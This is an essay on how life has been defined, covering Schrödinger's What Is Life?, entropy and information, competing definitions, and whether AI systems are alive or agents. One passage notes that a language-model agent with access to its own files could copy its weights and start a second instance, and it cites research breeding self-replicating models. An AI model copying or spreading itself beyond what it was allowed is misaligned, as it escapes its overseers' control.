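# Life as order, information and self-maintenance, and whether AI systems are alive or are agents

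## Order, information, control and agency: what the words mean

In 1944 the Austrian physicist Erwin Schrödinger published *What is Life?*, a short book based on public lectures he had given in Dublin the year before. He asked how physics and chemistry can account for what happens inside a living organism, and above all for its order. Most ordered things become disordered when left alone, but an organism keeps its form for years and passes it on to its offspring. He answered, in brief, that a stable hereditary script directs the organism, which draws on the order of its surroundings. Others have since identified life with evolution, with self-production, or with the use of information to persist.

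People now ask the same question about artificial intelligence, partly because Schrödinger put it in terms of order, energy and stored instructions, which are not unique to cells. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is highly ordered and runs on a steady supply of electricity, and a stored file determines how it behaves. *What Lives?* (Bender, Kofman and colleagues, 2025), a survey of researchers' definitions of life, lists artificial intelligence among the fields that make the question more urgent. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) gives the more practical reason that whether AI could compete with humans for the same niche depends on whether it is alive. That seems too strong, since a data centre competes with a town for water and power whether or not we call it alive. But a system that evolves does raise worries that a fixed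 one does not.

Whether an AI system is alive and whether it is an agent are separate questions. An agent is roughly something that acts on its surroundings for its own ends, though philosophers dispute most of that definition. Most people would say a seed in a packet is alive, but nobody would say it acts. A program that plans and carries out a long task might be an agent even though it doesn't eat or grow. Some researchers do merge the two ideas. In a survey by Bender and colleagues, the physiologist Denis Noble defined life as "self-creating agency". But the survey filed only 17 of its 68 definitions under autonomy, agency or goal-directedness, so answering one question settles the other only for people who already define life that way.

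### Entropy, free energy and information

Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements are compatible with a system's observed state. An observer learns very little about the molecules in a jar of air from a thermometer and a pressure gauge, because an enormous number of arrangements would give the same readings. If W is that number and all the arrangements are equally likely, the entropy is S = k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. The second law of thermodynamics is that the entropy of an isolated system does not fall at any scale large enough to see. Such a system drifts towards equilibrium, the state of highest entropy available to it, in which temperature and pressure have evened out and nothing further happens on its own.

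The law allows order to form locally. When water freezes on a cold night, its entropy falls, but the heat it gives off raises the entropy of the air by more.

Free energy is the part of a system's energy that can become work at a given temperature. At constant temperature T and constant volume, physicists write it as F = U − TS, where U is the system's internal energy and S is its entropy. The most work the system can do under these conditions is the drop in F as it reaches equilibrium. A charged torch battery can turn a motor, but a bath at room temperature can't run an engine, even though it holds far more energy.

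Information, in the sense the engineer Claude Shannon gave the word in 1948, is a reduction of uncertainty. A lock with eight switches, each either up or down, has 2⁸ = 256 possible settings. Someone with no idea which one is set lacks 8 bits of information, because she could find it with eight yes-or-no questions, each halving the possibilities. If she learns that exactly four switches are up, 70 settings remain. Her uncertainty falls to log₂ 70, or about 6.1 bits, so she has gained about 1.9 bits of information. The general formula for uncertainty, which also covers possibilities with unequal probabilities p, is H = −Σ p log₂ p. Thermodynamic entropy has the same form, and one bit of uncertainty about a system's microscopic arrangement corresponds to k ln 2 of entropy, where k is Boltzmann's constant.

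The lock also shows why low entropy, regular pattern and functional organisation are three different things. If the observer knows the setting exactly, her uncertainty is zero bits, whether the switches alternate up and down along the row or stand in a jumble. Only the alternating row is regular, because a short rule generates it. If the jumble opens the lock, it has a function that the alternating row lacks. It would lose that function if a locksmith rewired the lock to open with a different setting, but its entropy and pattern would stay the same. Function depends on what an arrangement does within something larger. A salt crystal has low entropy and a regular pattern but no function, while a stretch of a gene can look close to random and still be essential to the cell's survival.

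### Control, constraints and language models

In engineering, control means that a mechanism holds some quantity near a target despite unpredictable disturbances. The biologist Arthur Lander used this sense in his reply to Bender and colleagues, defining life as what arises when natural selection produces automatic control. A thermostat fails to meet that definition only because natural selection did not produce its control. People also use the word more loosely for anything that changes an outcome when it is changed, as when they say that a gene controls eye colour.

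A constraint is a structure that channels a process and stays essentially unchanged while the process runs. An explosion would normally push in all directions, but the cylinder of an engine channels it into the stroke of a piston. An enzyme speeds up one of the many reactions open to the molecules it acts on and comes out unchanged. Both eventually wear out, but over times much longer than one stroke or one reaction. An organism is a bounded living individual, of one cell or many, whose parts maintain one another, largely through such constraints.

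A language model takes in a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible next word or fragment is. The computer draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more, while most of the models Hintze bred in experiments on self-replication had between about 10,000 and 1.2 million. A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop with memory and tools, so that its outputs become actions. When the model writes a command, the surrounding program executes it and feeds back the result. Because weights are stored as an ordinary file, an agent with access to its own files could use such commands to copy its weights and start a second instance of itself.

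### Five families of definitions

*On the Liveliness of Artificial Life* (2023) collates 135 published definitions of life, the earliest from 1855, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Life* puts the total at perhaps thousands. Hintze sorts them into five families:

- On thermodynamic definitions, life maintains its order by consuming free energy from its environment.
- The Hungarian chemist Tibor Gánti, who first proposed his model in 1971, required a metabolism, a membrane and a template that carries information, all coupled together.
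- For the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, life is a network that produces its own components and its own boundary. Their word for this is autopoiesis.
- The Darwinian definition, which NASA uses as a working one, is "a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution".
- Cluster and graded accounts treat life as a family of properties, of which a thing may have more or fewer.

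Most of these definitions have familiar counterexamples. Cleland and Chyba (2002), in *Defining ‘Life’*, point out that thermodynamic definitions have difficulty excluding crystals and metabolic ones have difficulty excluding fire, while the Darwinian definition leaves out mules, which are sterile. They add that dismissing such cases as unimportant introduces criteria that the definition did not state. Crystals are a weaker objection to a definition that requires a continuing supply of free energy, because a crystal does not need one, but a flame meets that requirement. The mule example exposes a confusion between individuals and populations, because an individual animal metabolises but only a population undergoes Darwinian evolution.

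Cluster accounts avoid counter-examples by giving up necessary conditions. *The problem of defining life* (Abbott and Persson, 2026) tested one by scoring 32 entities, including a zebrafish, a snowflake, clay crystals, sperm and several kinds of virus, on some thirty criteria from textbooks and the research literature. Living and non-living things mostly fell into separate groups, though red blood cells and sperm were placed near parasitic bacteria, and viruses were grouped with non-living things. When Abbott and Persson counted the doubtful cases as alive, a standard statistical classifier got only 14 of the 32 entities right, but when they counted those cases as not alive, feeding and homeostasis (keeping a steady internal state) were enough to sort all 32 correctly. The best criteria therefore depend on how the doubtful cases are already classified, which a definition was supposed to decide.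 "Order" was a poor guide to whether something was alive under either count. Abbott and Persson did the scoring themselves and call the results preliminary.

The choice between families of definitions affects whether AI systems count as alive. Hintze finds language models "not so different from organisms" under the thermodynamic definition, but finds that they lack the metabolism and membrane that Gánti's definition requires. He finds them close to meeting the self-production definition, although they do not build their own boundary. He treats whether they meet the Darwinian definition, with the word "chemical" removed, as a question for experiment.

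### How far researchers disagree

In their survey, Bender and colleagues asked researchers whose published work bears on the nature of life to define it in about three sentences or to argue that nobody can. They received 68 answers, including 41 from the United States, with 14 countries represented in all. They first sorted the answers by hand, allowing each to fall under several headings, and no heading covered as many as a third of them. About three in ten answers invoked dynamics or self-organisation, 18 invoked energy or thermodynamics, 17 information or pattern, and 14 replication, heredity or evolution. Seven respondents opposed any strong definition, and 54% of the answers treated life as a matter of degree.

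They then had three language models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B) score how closely each pair of definitions agreed, on a scale from −1 to 1. They averaged 18 scores per pair and grouped the definitions by similarity into eight clusters. The two largest, "Cognitive Autonomy" with 24 members and "Dissipative Self-Organizing Systems" with 21, contain 66% of the definitions. The researchers interpret this as an emerging consensus on accounts that combine physical principles, information and goal-directedness.

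The data give little support for that reading, and the hand count, though cruder, is easier to trust. Bender and colleagues chose the respondents themselves and say that the group is not representative, so the crowded part of the map may reflect whom they invited. The three models produced between 7 and 11 clusters, and only 53.7% of pairs were grouped together by all three or separated by all three. The supplement to the version later published in *Biological Theory* gives the grouping by Claude alone. Its "Cognitive Agency" cluster includes Dan McShea and Wesley Wong, whom Bender and colleagues had placed by hand only among the opponents of a strong definition.

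Specialists can disagree just as sharply about a single case. Abbott and Persson report an almost even split in an informal poll of 40 biologists at Lund University on whether viruses are alive.

### The case against seeking a definition

Carol Cleland, a philosopher, and Christopher Chyba, an astrobiologist, think that such disputes cannot yet be settled. They argue that a definition analyses a concept people already have. This works for "bachelor", because human convention determines who is one, but not for natural kinds, the categories whose membership does not depend on convention. Before molecular theory, people could define water only by observable properties, such as being wet, odourless and thirst-quenching, which other substances might share. Chemists settled what water is with a theory of molecules, which identifies it as H₂O. Biologists have no comparable theory of living systems,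 so they argue over which familiar features are essential. Cleland and Chyba leave open whether life is a natural kind. If it is not, how to define it will always be a choice of words. Benner (2010), in *Defining Life*, likewise holds that any definition takes its meaning from some theory.

The philosopher Edouard Machery gives a different argument against trying to define life. If the concept is the everyday one, evidence about how people use it shows that it cannot be defined. If it is a scientific one, a definition may be possible but is pointless.

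Calling the definition of life pointless seems too harsh when somebody has to act on the answer. NASA's Viking landers carried an experiment to Mars, and the head of the biology team wrote in 1978 that its result would by itself almost certainly have passed for evidence of life. Another instrument on board found no organic molecules, and most scientists concluded that there was no life there. Cleland and Chyba observe that this instrument had become a life detector by default, and that using it as one relied on a biochemical definition nobody had set out to test. Cleland proposes working with tentative criteria and looking for anomalies. Abbott and Persson doubt that this is enough, since researchers without any definition would not know how to recognise an unfamiliar form of life.

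### Eight test cases

Without an agreed definition, we can still check which things meet a proposed criterion. Eight cases are useful for this, most of them long-standing examples in the debate.

- A salt crystal grows as brine dries out. It then keeps its regular lattice for as long as it stays dry, with no supply of energy at all.
- A candle flame lasts only while wax vapour and oxygen flow into it. It holds its shape although its matter changes from moment to moment, and its heat melts the wax that feeds it.
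- A virus is genetic material in a protein coat. It evolves, but has no metabolism outside a host cell. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records three camps: some biologists call it alive, some deny it, and some hold that it lives only inside an infected cell and is otherwise a kind of seed.
- A mule feeds, heals and looks after itself, and with very rare exceptions cannot breed.
- A dried bacterial spore has next to no metabolism, sometimes for years, and resumes growth when water and nutrients return. It weakens an argument that Hintze reports from a 2023 paper by De Collibus, that language models are not alive because people can switch them off and restart them. A spore stops and restarts too.
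- A thermostat controls the temperature of a room. Somebody else chooses the target, and the device survives perfectly well if the room goes cold.
- A stored file of weights contains a great deal of information and does nothing until a computer loads it. Its copies are exact, so copying alone gives natural selection no variation to work on.
- A running language-model agent acts on its surroundings, keeps notes and corrects some of its own errors. People supply its hardware and its electricity, and usually its task.

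## Schrödinger's argument from the permanence of genes

Schrödinger did not set out to sort cases like these. The philosopher Nicholson (2025), in *What Is Life? Revisited*, reads the whole book as an attempt to explain biological order and thinks that Schrödinger never addresses the question in his title. That is slightly too strong. Schrödinger (1944), in *What Is Life?*, does remark that we call matter alive when it goes on "doing something" for much longer than we would expect of an inanimate thing. But the remark comes in a digression on entropy, and his main argument starts from a puzzle about genes. In steps, it goes like this:

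1. The laws by which physics explains orderly behaviour are statistical, and they are accurate only when very many particles take part.
2. An organism's order depends on its genes, and a gene has too few atoms for that sort of accuracy.
3. Genes nevertheless keep their structure for centuries.
4. Something other than averaging must therefore protect them, and the only candidate is the quantum-mechanical bonding that makes solids solid.
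5. A gene also has to specify a great deal in very little space, so its structure cannot repeat as an ordinary crystal's does.
6. An organism therefore gets its characteristic order from order that already exists in its genes.

### Order from large numbers

At any temperature above absolute zero, heat keeps atoms and molecules jostling at random. Physicists can still state precise laws because the randomness averages out over large numbers. Schrödinger gave the example of fog in a glass vessel. Under a microscope, a single droplet jerks about unpredictably, but the fog as a whole sinks at a steady speed that depends on the droplets' size and weight and on the viscosity of the air. Similarly, dye at one end of a tank of water spreads until the colour is even, although no force pushes any molecule towards the clear end. Schrödinger called this kind of regularity "order from disorder".

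He also estimated how accurate such a law is. If it rests on n independently moving particles, its relative error is about 1/√n. Chance deviations partly cancel, so the typical deviation grows in proportion to √n, while the total grows in proportion to n. If a small region of gas contains 100 molecules on average, a count at any one moment will typically be out by about 10, or 10%. If the average is 1,000,000, the count will typically be out by about 1,000, or 0.1%. A cubic centimetre of ordinary air contains about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ molecules, so the error there is about two parts in ten billion.

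### Why genes looked like a problem

Schrödinger thought these laws could not explain an organism's order as they explain that of sinking fog, though a physicist who knew only these laws would expect them to. He took an organism's order to depend on its genes, which are tiny. He first estimated that a gene contained no more than about a million atoms. In chapter 4 of *What Is Life?* he used X-ray evidence to lower the estimate to around 1,000, "and possibly much less". By the square-root rule, 1,000 atoms give an error of about 3%, which is far too large for a structure that has to withstand constant jostling for a lifetime and then pass to the next generation.

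Yet genes do last. Schrödinger's example was the Habsburg lip, a protruding lower jaw and lip that ran in the Austrian ruling family. Nicholson reproduces portraits that show it in Charles V, born in 1500, and still in Archduke Albrecht, who died in 1895. The gene was at body temperature, about 310 degrees above absolute zero, the whole time. Phillips (2021), in *Schrödinger's "What is Life?" at 75*, gives the more extreme case of the Hox genes, which lay out the body plans of animals from flies to humans. They have stayed recognizably similar in the 50 million years or so since India ran into Asia and pushed up the Himalayas. This is weaker evidence of the molecule's stability than it looks, because natural selection also keeps the genes similar by removing animals whose body plans go wrong.

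Chapter 7 of *What Is Life?* contrasts cells with radioactive matter. Nobody can predict when a single radioactive atom will decay, though large numbers of them follow an exact law. But in a cell, a group of atoms that exists in only one copy produces orderly events.

The weakest step in the argument is the inference that genes would be unreliable because they contain few atoms. The square-root rule does not apply to the atoms in a molecule, because they do not move independently. A molecule of table sugar has 45 atoms and keeps its structure in a kitchen cupboard for years. The structural chemist Max Perutz made a related complaint in The Scientist in 1987, writing that Schrödinger "jumps" to the conclusion that the physics of his day fails after reading that a cell generally has no more than two copies of each gene.

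Schrödinger knew that molecules hold together. He wrote in chapter 5 of *What Is Life?* that the idea of the gene as a molecule was already a commonplace among biologists. He wanted to explain why any molecule is so durable. Classical statistical physics could not explain this, but chemists had accepted the solution for some time.

### A solid that does not repeat

Schrödinger took his answer from quantum mechanics, which Walter Heitler and Fritz London had used in 1926 and 1927 to explain the chemical bond. He argued that the forces they described, which make a crystal rigid, also hold a gene together. He treated a molecule, a solid and a crystal as the same sort of thing, in contrast to gases, liquids and amorphous matter.

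An ordinary crystal could not serve as hereditary material, however, because its pattern repeats. Schrödinger therefore proposed that a gene is an aperiodic crystal, a solid in which each atom or group of atoms has its own role. He compared an ordinary crystal to wallpaper that repeats one motif, and an aperiodic crystal to a Raphael tapestry.

A few kinds of part, arranged without a repeating pattern, can specify a great deal. Morse code's two signs, the dot and the dash, give 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 30 combinations in groups of up to four, more than enough for the alphabet. Three signs in groups of up to ten give 88,572. A molecule with many more positions than that has a practically unlimited number of possible arrangements, all of them stable. A gene could therefore carry a detailed specification, although an irregular arrangement need not do anything.

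Schrödinger guessed that the genetic material was a large protein. In the year his book came out, Oswald Avery and two colleagues published an experiment suggesting that it was DNA.

### How long a gene should last

Quantum mechanics also gave Schrödinger an account of mutation. A molecule can exist only in certain separate states, so it can't drift gradually from one arrangement of its atoms to another. To rearrange itself into a different stable form, it has to gain enough energy to get over a threshold, W. Heat supplies that energy by chance, and the chance depends on how W compares with kT, the typical energy of heat motion at absolute temperature T (k is Boltzmann's constant). The expected wait is

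t = τ·exp(W/kT)

where τ is roughly the time of one molecular vibration, 10⁻¹³ or 10⁻¹⁴ seconds. Taking the shorter value gives these waits:

| W/kT | exp(W/kT) | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.1 × 10¹³ | 0.1 seconds |
| 50 | 5.2 × 10²¹ | 1.6 years |
| 60 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 36,000 years |

*What Is Life?* estimates in chapter 4 that a molecule with a threshold of 30 would last roughly a tenth of a second before falling apart, one with an intermediate threshold 16 months, and one with a threshold of 60 about 30,000 years. Doubling the threshold from 30 to 60 lengthens the wait some ten trillion times because the threshold is in the exponent.

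The same formula explains why mutations happen and why they are rare. If the average wait is 36,000 years, each copy of a gene has about a 1 in 36,000 chance of jumping in any given year, so among a million copies about 28 will jump each year. The change is sudden because there is no stable arrangement halfway. The new form can be as durable as the old one, so descendants inherit it and natural selection can act on it. Warmth should make mutations more frequent. If W/kT is 60 at 300 degrees above absolute zero, warming the organism by 10 degrees lowers it to about 58 and cuts the wait by a factor of seven.

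But the formula gives the lifetime of a single molecule, whereas the Habsburgs passed on copies of copies. Copying can go wrong however stable each finished copy is, and Schrödinger's account of bonds does not explain the accuracy of copying.

### The code-script

Schrödinger called the hereditary structure a code-script. He wrote that the chromosomes contain the entire pattern of an individual's development and of its functioning as an adult. A mind that could trace every cause, he said, could tell from their structure whether an egg would become, under suitable conditions, a speckled hen, a beetle, a rhododendron or a woman. He held that the script also carries out its own instructions, so that it is "architect's plan and builder's craft" in one.

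Many writers credit Schrödinger with foreseeing the genetic code, but Nicholson, following several earlier commentators, thinks they have confused two senses of "code". A code can be a cipher, which replaces one set of signs with another, as Morse replaces letters with dots and dashes. It can also be a body of rules or instructions, like the Highway Code. The genetic code, which researchers finished working out in 1966, is a cipher, because it matches each group of three units in DNA or RNA with one of the building blocks of proteins or with a signal to stop. On Nicholson's reading, Schrödinger meant instructions for building and running an organism, and used Morse only to show how many combinations a few signs allow. Nicholson sees Schrödinger's code-script as the forerunner of the "genetic program", an idea that biologists introduced in 1961 by comparing the genome to a computer program.

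Nicholson's reading still seems the better one, although one phrase in chapter 6 seems to count against it. Schrödinger writes there that the miniature code should be "in one-to-one correspondence" with a plan of development, which sounds like a cipher. But he is matching a whole script with a whole plan, and he never suggests a table for translating one element at a time. On Nicholson's reading, Schrödinger expected the miniature code to do far more than the genetic code turned out to do, since a table for making proteins does not by itself specify where a wing should go.

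### Clockwork and "other laws of physics"

If genes are solids that heat hardly disturbs, then an organism has a source of order that fog lacks. Schrödinger called this "order from order" and compared an organism to a clock. A clock's parts are solid and large enough that heat motion makes no practical difference, so it runs much as it would at absolute zero, where molecular disorder vanishes. He thought an organism also depends on a solid, the aperiodic crystal of its genes.

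It is unclear how far Schrödinger meant to push the comparison. In chapter 7 he concludes that life rests on a "pure mechanism", but in chapter 6 he says only that an organism behaves mechanically "in part of its behaviour" and that life is based "partly" on existing order. Nicholson takes him to hold that statistical order plays no role in explaining life, but the wording of chapter 6 supports a weaker claim.

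In the book's best-known sentence, from the same chapter, Schrödinger writes that living matter obeys the established laws of physics but probably also involves "other laws of physics" that nobody has yet discovered. To keep readers from taking this as an appeal to a vital force, he describes an engineer who knows only steam engines and comes across an electric generator. The engineer recognises the copper and iron but can't see how the machine works. He concludes that familiar materials, put together in an unfamiliar way, behave in ways he has yet to study, not that a ghost drives the machine. In a letter of October 1942 to the chemist Frederick Donnan, Schrödinger dismissed vital forces as "nonsense" and attributed what is different about living matter to how the molecules in a cell are arranged.

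The new laws would presumably describe how order in a few molecules governs events in a whole body. Schrödinger left that to biochemists, which is a serious gap. Max Delbrück, a physicist who had turned to biology, pointed it out in a 1945 review. He objected that Schrödinger opens the book by treating random fluctuations as an insurmountable obstacle to understanding the cell and then forgets about them. Even a perfectly stable gene acts only through other molecules, which are also subject to heat motion.

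### What he took from others

Delbrück had more right than most to complain, because much of the physics was his. In 1935 he had published a long paper in German on mutation and the structure of genes, with the geneticist Nikolai Timoféeff-Ressovsky and the radiation physicist Karl Zimmer. Schrödinger took from it the idea that a gene is a stable unit of molecular size, and that a mutation is a jump from one stable arrangement of atoms to another. Schrödinger credited the picture mainly to Delbrück, and said that if it failed "we would have to give up further attempts".

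Schrödinger did not adopt the paper's conclusion. Its last paragraph rejects the idea that development starts from individual genes and attributes it to operations of the cell, or even to processes between cells. Nicholson traces Schrödinger's contrary view to the American geneticist Hermann Muller, whose 1929 paper "The Gene as the Basis of Life" made genes the primary agents behind an organism's form and functions. *What Is Life?* never cites Muller, but the notebook that Schrödinger used for a 1933 lecture in Berlin contains a card listing Muller's paper, and the notebook's pages show that he studied the paper closely. Another source was Donnan, who in 1928 had compared the growth of an embryo to building a house from the plans of "an invisible architect".

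Muller's view was extreme among geneticists at the time, so Schrödinger was not simply repeating what biologists believed. The physicist Paul Ewald, who drew Schrödinger's attention to the 1935 paper, recalled that Schrödinger wanted a few articles to support his position and had no interest in a thorough survey.

### Why he wrote the book

Schrödinger was in his mid-fifties and had no training in biology. Nicholson argues that he turned to it because of a dispute in physics. On the standard interpretation of quantum mechanics, due largely to Niels Bohr and Werner Heisenberg, individual atomic events are not fully determined by what came before. Schrödinger never accepted this, and it angered him even more when colleagues applied the idea to biology and psychology. In 1932 the German physicist Pascual Jordan proposed that organisms amplify the undetermined behaviour of single atoms until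 it affects the whole body, and that we experience the result as free will. If quantum mechanics made heredity strictly determined, Jordan's argument from atomic behaviour to free will would fail.

The best evidence is a letter that Schrödinger wrote to the geneticist Cyril Darlington in about June 1943. He names Bohr and Jordan among the physicists who had "played about" with indeterminacy in living matter, and adds that the feature of life most in need of explanation is its "incredibly strict determinacy", which quantum theory protects against heat. The book's odd epilogue on determinism and free will, which draws on Hindu philosophy and baffled most reviewers, is also evidence. The book's first publisher, in Dublin, would not publish it unless he removed the epilogue, and he let the deal collapse even though the proofs had already been made.

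Other historians point to Schrödinger's botanist father, to a speculative book on inherited memory that fascinated him as a student, and to his habit of wandering into other fields. Nicholson allows that these may have played a part, but they don't explain the epilogue, and his account does. Schrödinger himself gives a different "only motive" for writing, the expectation of "other laws of physics", which is a little awkward for Nicholson's account. The two motives are compatible if he expected those laws to be deterministic, as the letter to Darlington suggests. His motives help explain why he was so ready to believe Muller, but they don't count for or against the argument itself.

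### Perutz's verdict and the book's influence

Perutz, who won a Nobel Prize for working out the structure of haemoglobin, reassessed the book for Schrödinger's centenary in 1987. He concluded that its true claims were not original and that most of its original claims were already known to be false when Schrödinger wrote it. He complained that the genetics was out of date and that Schrödinger had missed the 1941 proposal that each gene controls one enzyme. He also argued that a better grasp of chemistry would have removed the puzzle about the stability of genes.

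Perutz is plainly right about the gene as a molecule and mutation as a jump, and Schrödinger had said much the same himself. But Perutz's verdict leaves out the code. Nicholson credits Schrödinger with bringing the term "code" into genetics, nearly a decade before the double helix and before biologists generally talked about information. Schrödinger was right that a molecule can store a specification in the order of its parts, though he exaggerated how much that order specifies.

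Schrödinger's *What Is Life?* sold more than 100,000 copies, according to the Nobel Prize organisation's *Perspectives*. James Watson, Francis Crick and Maurice Wilkins, who shared the Nobel Prize for the structure of DNA, all said that it had influenced them. Some historians discount this testimony because such tributes began with Wilkins's Nobel lecture in 1962, by which time molecular biologists had something to gain from claiming a famous physicist as a predecessor. The historian Evelyn Fox Keller found no suggestion in the book that had proved useful for research.

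Nicholson answers with earlier documents. In August 1953, months after publishing the double helix with Watson, Crick wrote to tell Schrödinger how important the book had been to them both. In lecture notes from 1958, the French biologist Jacques Monod credited Schrödinger with stressing the stability and rigidity of large biological molecules. These documents show that leading researchers read the book early and that at least one of them took ideas from it.

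Nicholson's larger claim is that Schrödinger helped establish molecular biologists' picture of the cell as a machine of rigid parts, controlled by its genes and little affected by chance. The evidence for this is weaker. Much of it is similarity between Schrödinger's writing and that of later authors, and Muller had already described genes as controlling the cell by 1929. Nicholson grants that the chemist Linus Pauling and others developed the theory that molecules fit together by shape without Schrödinger's help. He claims only that the book was one influence among several, and there is good evidence that it influenced Monod, at least.

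Phillips, a biophysicist, defends the book on other grounds. He reads it as a manifesto whose central demand, that physics should explain what happens inside an organism, remains largely unmet. He may well be right, but his point would hold even if Schrödinger had been wrong about genes.

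## Negative entropy and the limits of a thermodynamic test for life

A durable gene does not stop the rest of the body from decaying. In chapter 6 of *What Is Life?*, Schrödinger set aside his discussion of heredity to ask why a living body does not drift towards equilibrium the way a corpse does. He answered that an organism feeds on "negative entropy", his name for what it draws from its surroundings to offset the entropy it produces.

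If this were unique to living things, we would have a test for life that doesn't depend on cells, genes or carbon, and an AI system could in principle pass it.

### The entropy balance of a living body

The second law forbids a fall in entropy only in an isolated system, and no active organism is isolated. For a system that exchanges heat and matter with its surroundings, physicists split the change in entropy into two parts:

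dS/dt = σ + J

Here S is the system's entropy, σ is the rate at which processes inside it produce entropy, and J is the net rate at which entropy flows in from outside. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) describes this as the traditional approach to open systems. The second law requires only that σ is never negative. J can be positive or negative, so a system can maintain or increase its order if it sends entropy out at least as fast as it produces it. An adult's body changes little from day to day, so dS/dt is close to zero and J is close to −σ.

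A resting adult gives off about 100 watts of heat at a body temperature of about 310 kelvin. Heat that leaves at temperature T carries away entropy equal to the heat divided by T, so the body exports 100/310 = 0.32 joules per kelvin every second, or about 28,000 joules per kelvin a day. At k ln 2 per bit, the export each second equals 3.4 × 10²² bits of microscopic uncertainty. A room at 293 kelvin gains slightly more entropy than the body loses, 0.34 joules per kelvin each second, because heat produces further entropy as it flows from a warm body into cooler air.

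The body exports nearly all its entropy as heat, though matter carries some too. If the body ran on pure glucose, the carbon dioxide and water it gave off would contain more entropy than the glucose and oxygen it took in, but the difference would add only about 0.01 joules per kelvin to the entropy exported each second.

Schrödinger attributed the reliability of heredity to the strength of the gene's bonds, but it also depends on some of the energy that ends up as that heat. Nicholson points out that proteins in the cell proofread and correct new copies of DNA, and that cells use a considerable part of their energy to limit the effects of random molecular motion. Schrödinger discussed this supply of energy separately from the stability of genes.

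### Negative entropy or free energy

In *Schrödinger's contributions to chemistry and biology*, a chapter in a 1987 centenary volume, the chemist Linus Pauling called Schrödinger's thermodynamics vague and superficial and complained that Schrödinger should have discussed free energy. He thought Schrödinger had contributed nothing to our understanding of life. Gnaiger (1994) included this verdict in an imagined conversation between Schrödinger, Pauling and Perutz.

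Food is useful mainly because its reaction with oxygen releases a great deal of energy, rather than because its own molecules are in a low-entropy state. Glucose is an example. At constant pressure, chemists use a version of free energy written G = H − TS, where H is the system's energy plus the work of making room for it against the surrounding pressure. Burning a mole of glucose (180 grams) at 25 °C lowers G by about 2,880 kilojoules. The heat released accounts for about 2,800 of these, and the rise in the entropy of the materials themselves for only about 77.

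Pauling was right that free energy is the better quantity for a chemist to work with, but his disagreement with Schrödinger was mostly about exposition, since Schrödinger's version gives the same total if we count the surroundings too. At constant temperature and pressure, when the only work done is against that pressure, the drop in free energy divided by the absolute temperature equals the total entropy produced in the system and its surroundings. For the mole of glucose, that is 2,880/298, or about 9.7 kilojoules per kelvin.

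Schrödinger's wording led him into one real mistake. In the chapter he mocked restaurant menus that listed the energy content of each dish, because an adult's energy content stays constant and one calorie is worth as much as another. He took this back in a note to the chapter. He wrote that he would have used free energy if he had been addressing physicists alone, but feared that ordinary readers would not notice how much "free" changes the meaning of "energy". He also agreed with the physicist Francis Simon that his argument could not explain why people eat organic compounds and not charcoal or powdered diamond. Coal together with the oxygen needed to burn it is also highly ordered, in the physicist's sense. A body can use only the free energy that its enzymes can release, and total entropy does not show which foods can supply it.

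Others had reconciled life with the second law before Schrödinger, though popular accounts often credit him with being the first. In his note, he wrote that entropy with a negative sign was not his invention and referred readers to Ludwig Boltzmann, the Austrian physicist who gave entropy its statistical meaning. In a lecture in 1886, Boltzmann had described the struggle for existence as a struggle for entropy, which becomes available as energy passes from the hot sun to the cold earth. In 1928, Donnan made the argument in the terms Pauling wanted, explaining that organisms live on the free energy of surroundings that are not in equilibrium. Schrödinger almost certainly knew Donnan's views, since Donnan was the friend who, as Nicholson recounts, negotiated the publication of *What Is Life?* with Cambridge University Press.

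### Dissipative structures

The entropy balance shows that order can survive, but not how it arises. A supply of free energy can also warm a bucket of water evenly, without creating any order. From the 1960s the Belgian chemist Ilya Prigogine and his colleagues studied systems in which a flow of energy does produce a pattern, and called these patterns dissipative structures.

Kauffman (2020), in *Answering Schrödinger's "What Is Life?"*, describes a shallow pan of oil heated from below. If the bottom is only a little warmer than the top, heat passes upwards through the random motion of the molecules, and friction and conduction smooth out any blob of warm oil that begins to rise. Past a certain temperature difference, they can no longer do so. Warm oil rises, cooler oil sinks to replace it, and the liquid forms a regular array of hexagonal or roll-shaped currents called Bénard cells, which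 disappear when the heating stops. Bénard cells, hurricanes and whirlpools are all dissipative structures. Kauffman says that such structures were unknown when Schrödinger wrote. The theory did not yet exist, but the French physicist Henri Bénard had described the cells in 1900.

Hexagons form in the heated oil by a different mechanism from Schrödinger's "order from disorder", though both produce a regular result from random molecular motion. In Schrödinger's tank of dye, chance movements cancel out, and the even colour is an equilibrium that lasts without any supply of energy. In the oil, a chance movement grows because rising oil draws up more warm oil behind it, and the resulting pattern exists only away from equilibrium. Averaging over large numbers of molecules explains why the oil flows smoothly but not why it forms hexagons.

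Nicholson counts self-organised patterns as further kinds of order from disorder that Schrödinger did not consider. They matter in some parts of biology, but a striking pattern is weak evidence of how it formed. The evenly spaced ridges on the roof of a mammal's mouth appear to come from two interacting proteins, one that promotes ridges and one that inhibits them. Many theorists expected the stripes of the early fruit-fly embryo to form by self-organisation too, but they turned out to depend on a long cascade of genes, set off by a gradient of molecules already present in the egg.

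Bénard cells also take their form from the shape of the pan, which they did not build. Kauffman sees this as the main difference between them and organisms, which use released energy to build the structures that channel that energy.

### England's lower bound

Another approach has been to look for a minimum price of reproduction. The physicist Jeremy England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, began from the fact that the laws governing molecules work equally well in reverse. If a change from one exact microscopic arrangement to another releases heat Q into surroundings at temperature T, that change is exp(Q/kT) times as probable as its reverse. A bacterium corresponds to an enormous number of such arrangements, so England averaged over them and obtained an inequality:

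Q/kT + Δs ≥ ln(P₁/P₂)

Q is now the average heat released, and Δs is the change in entropy inside the container, in units of k, including the changes from using up food and producing waste. P₁ is the probability of the change, and P₂ is the probability of its reversal. The less reversible a process is, the more entropy it must produce.

For a replicator, P₁ is the chance that it makes a copy in some short period, and P₂ is the chance that the new copy reverts to its original ingredients. If g and δ are the rates of these two events, the right-hand side becomes ln(g/δ). If a replicator is a thousand times more likely to copy itself than its copy is to revert, it must produce at least ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 units of entropy per copy. If Δs is zero, it releases at least 6.9kT of heat.

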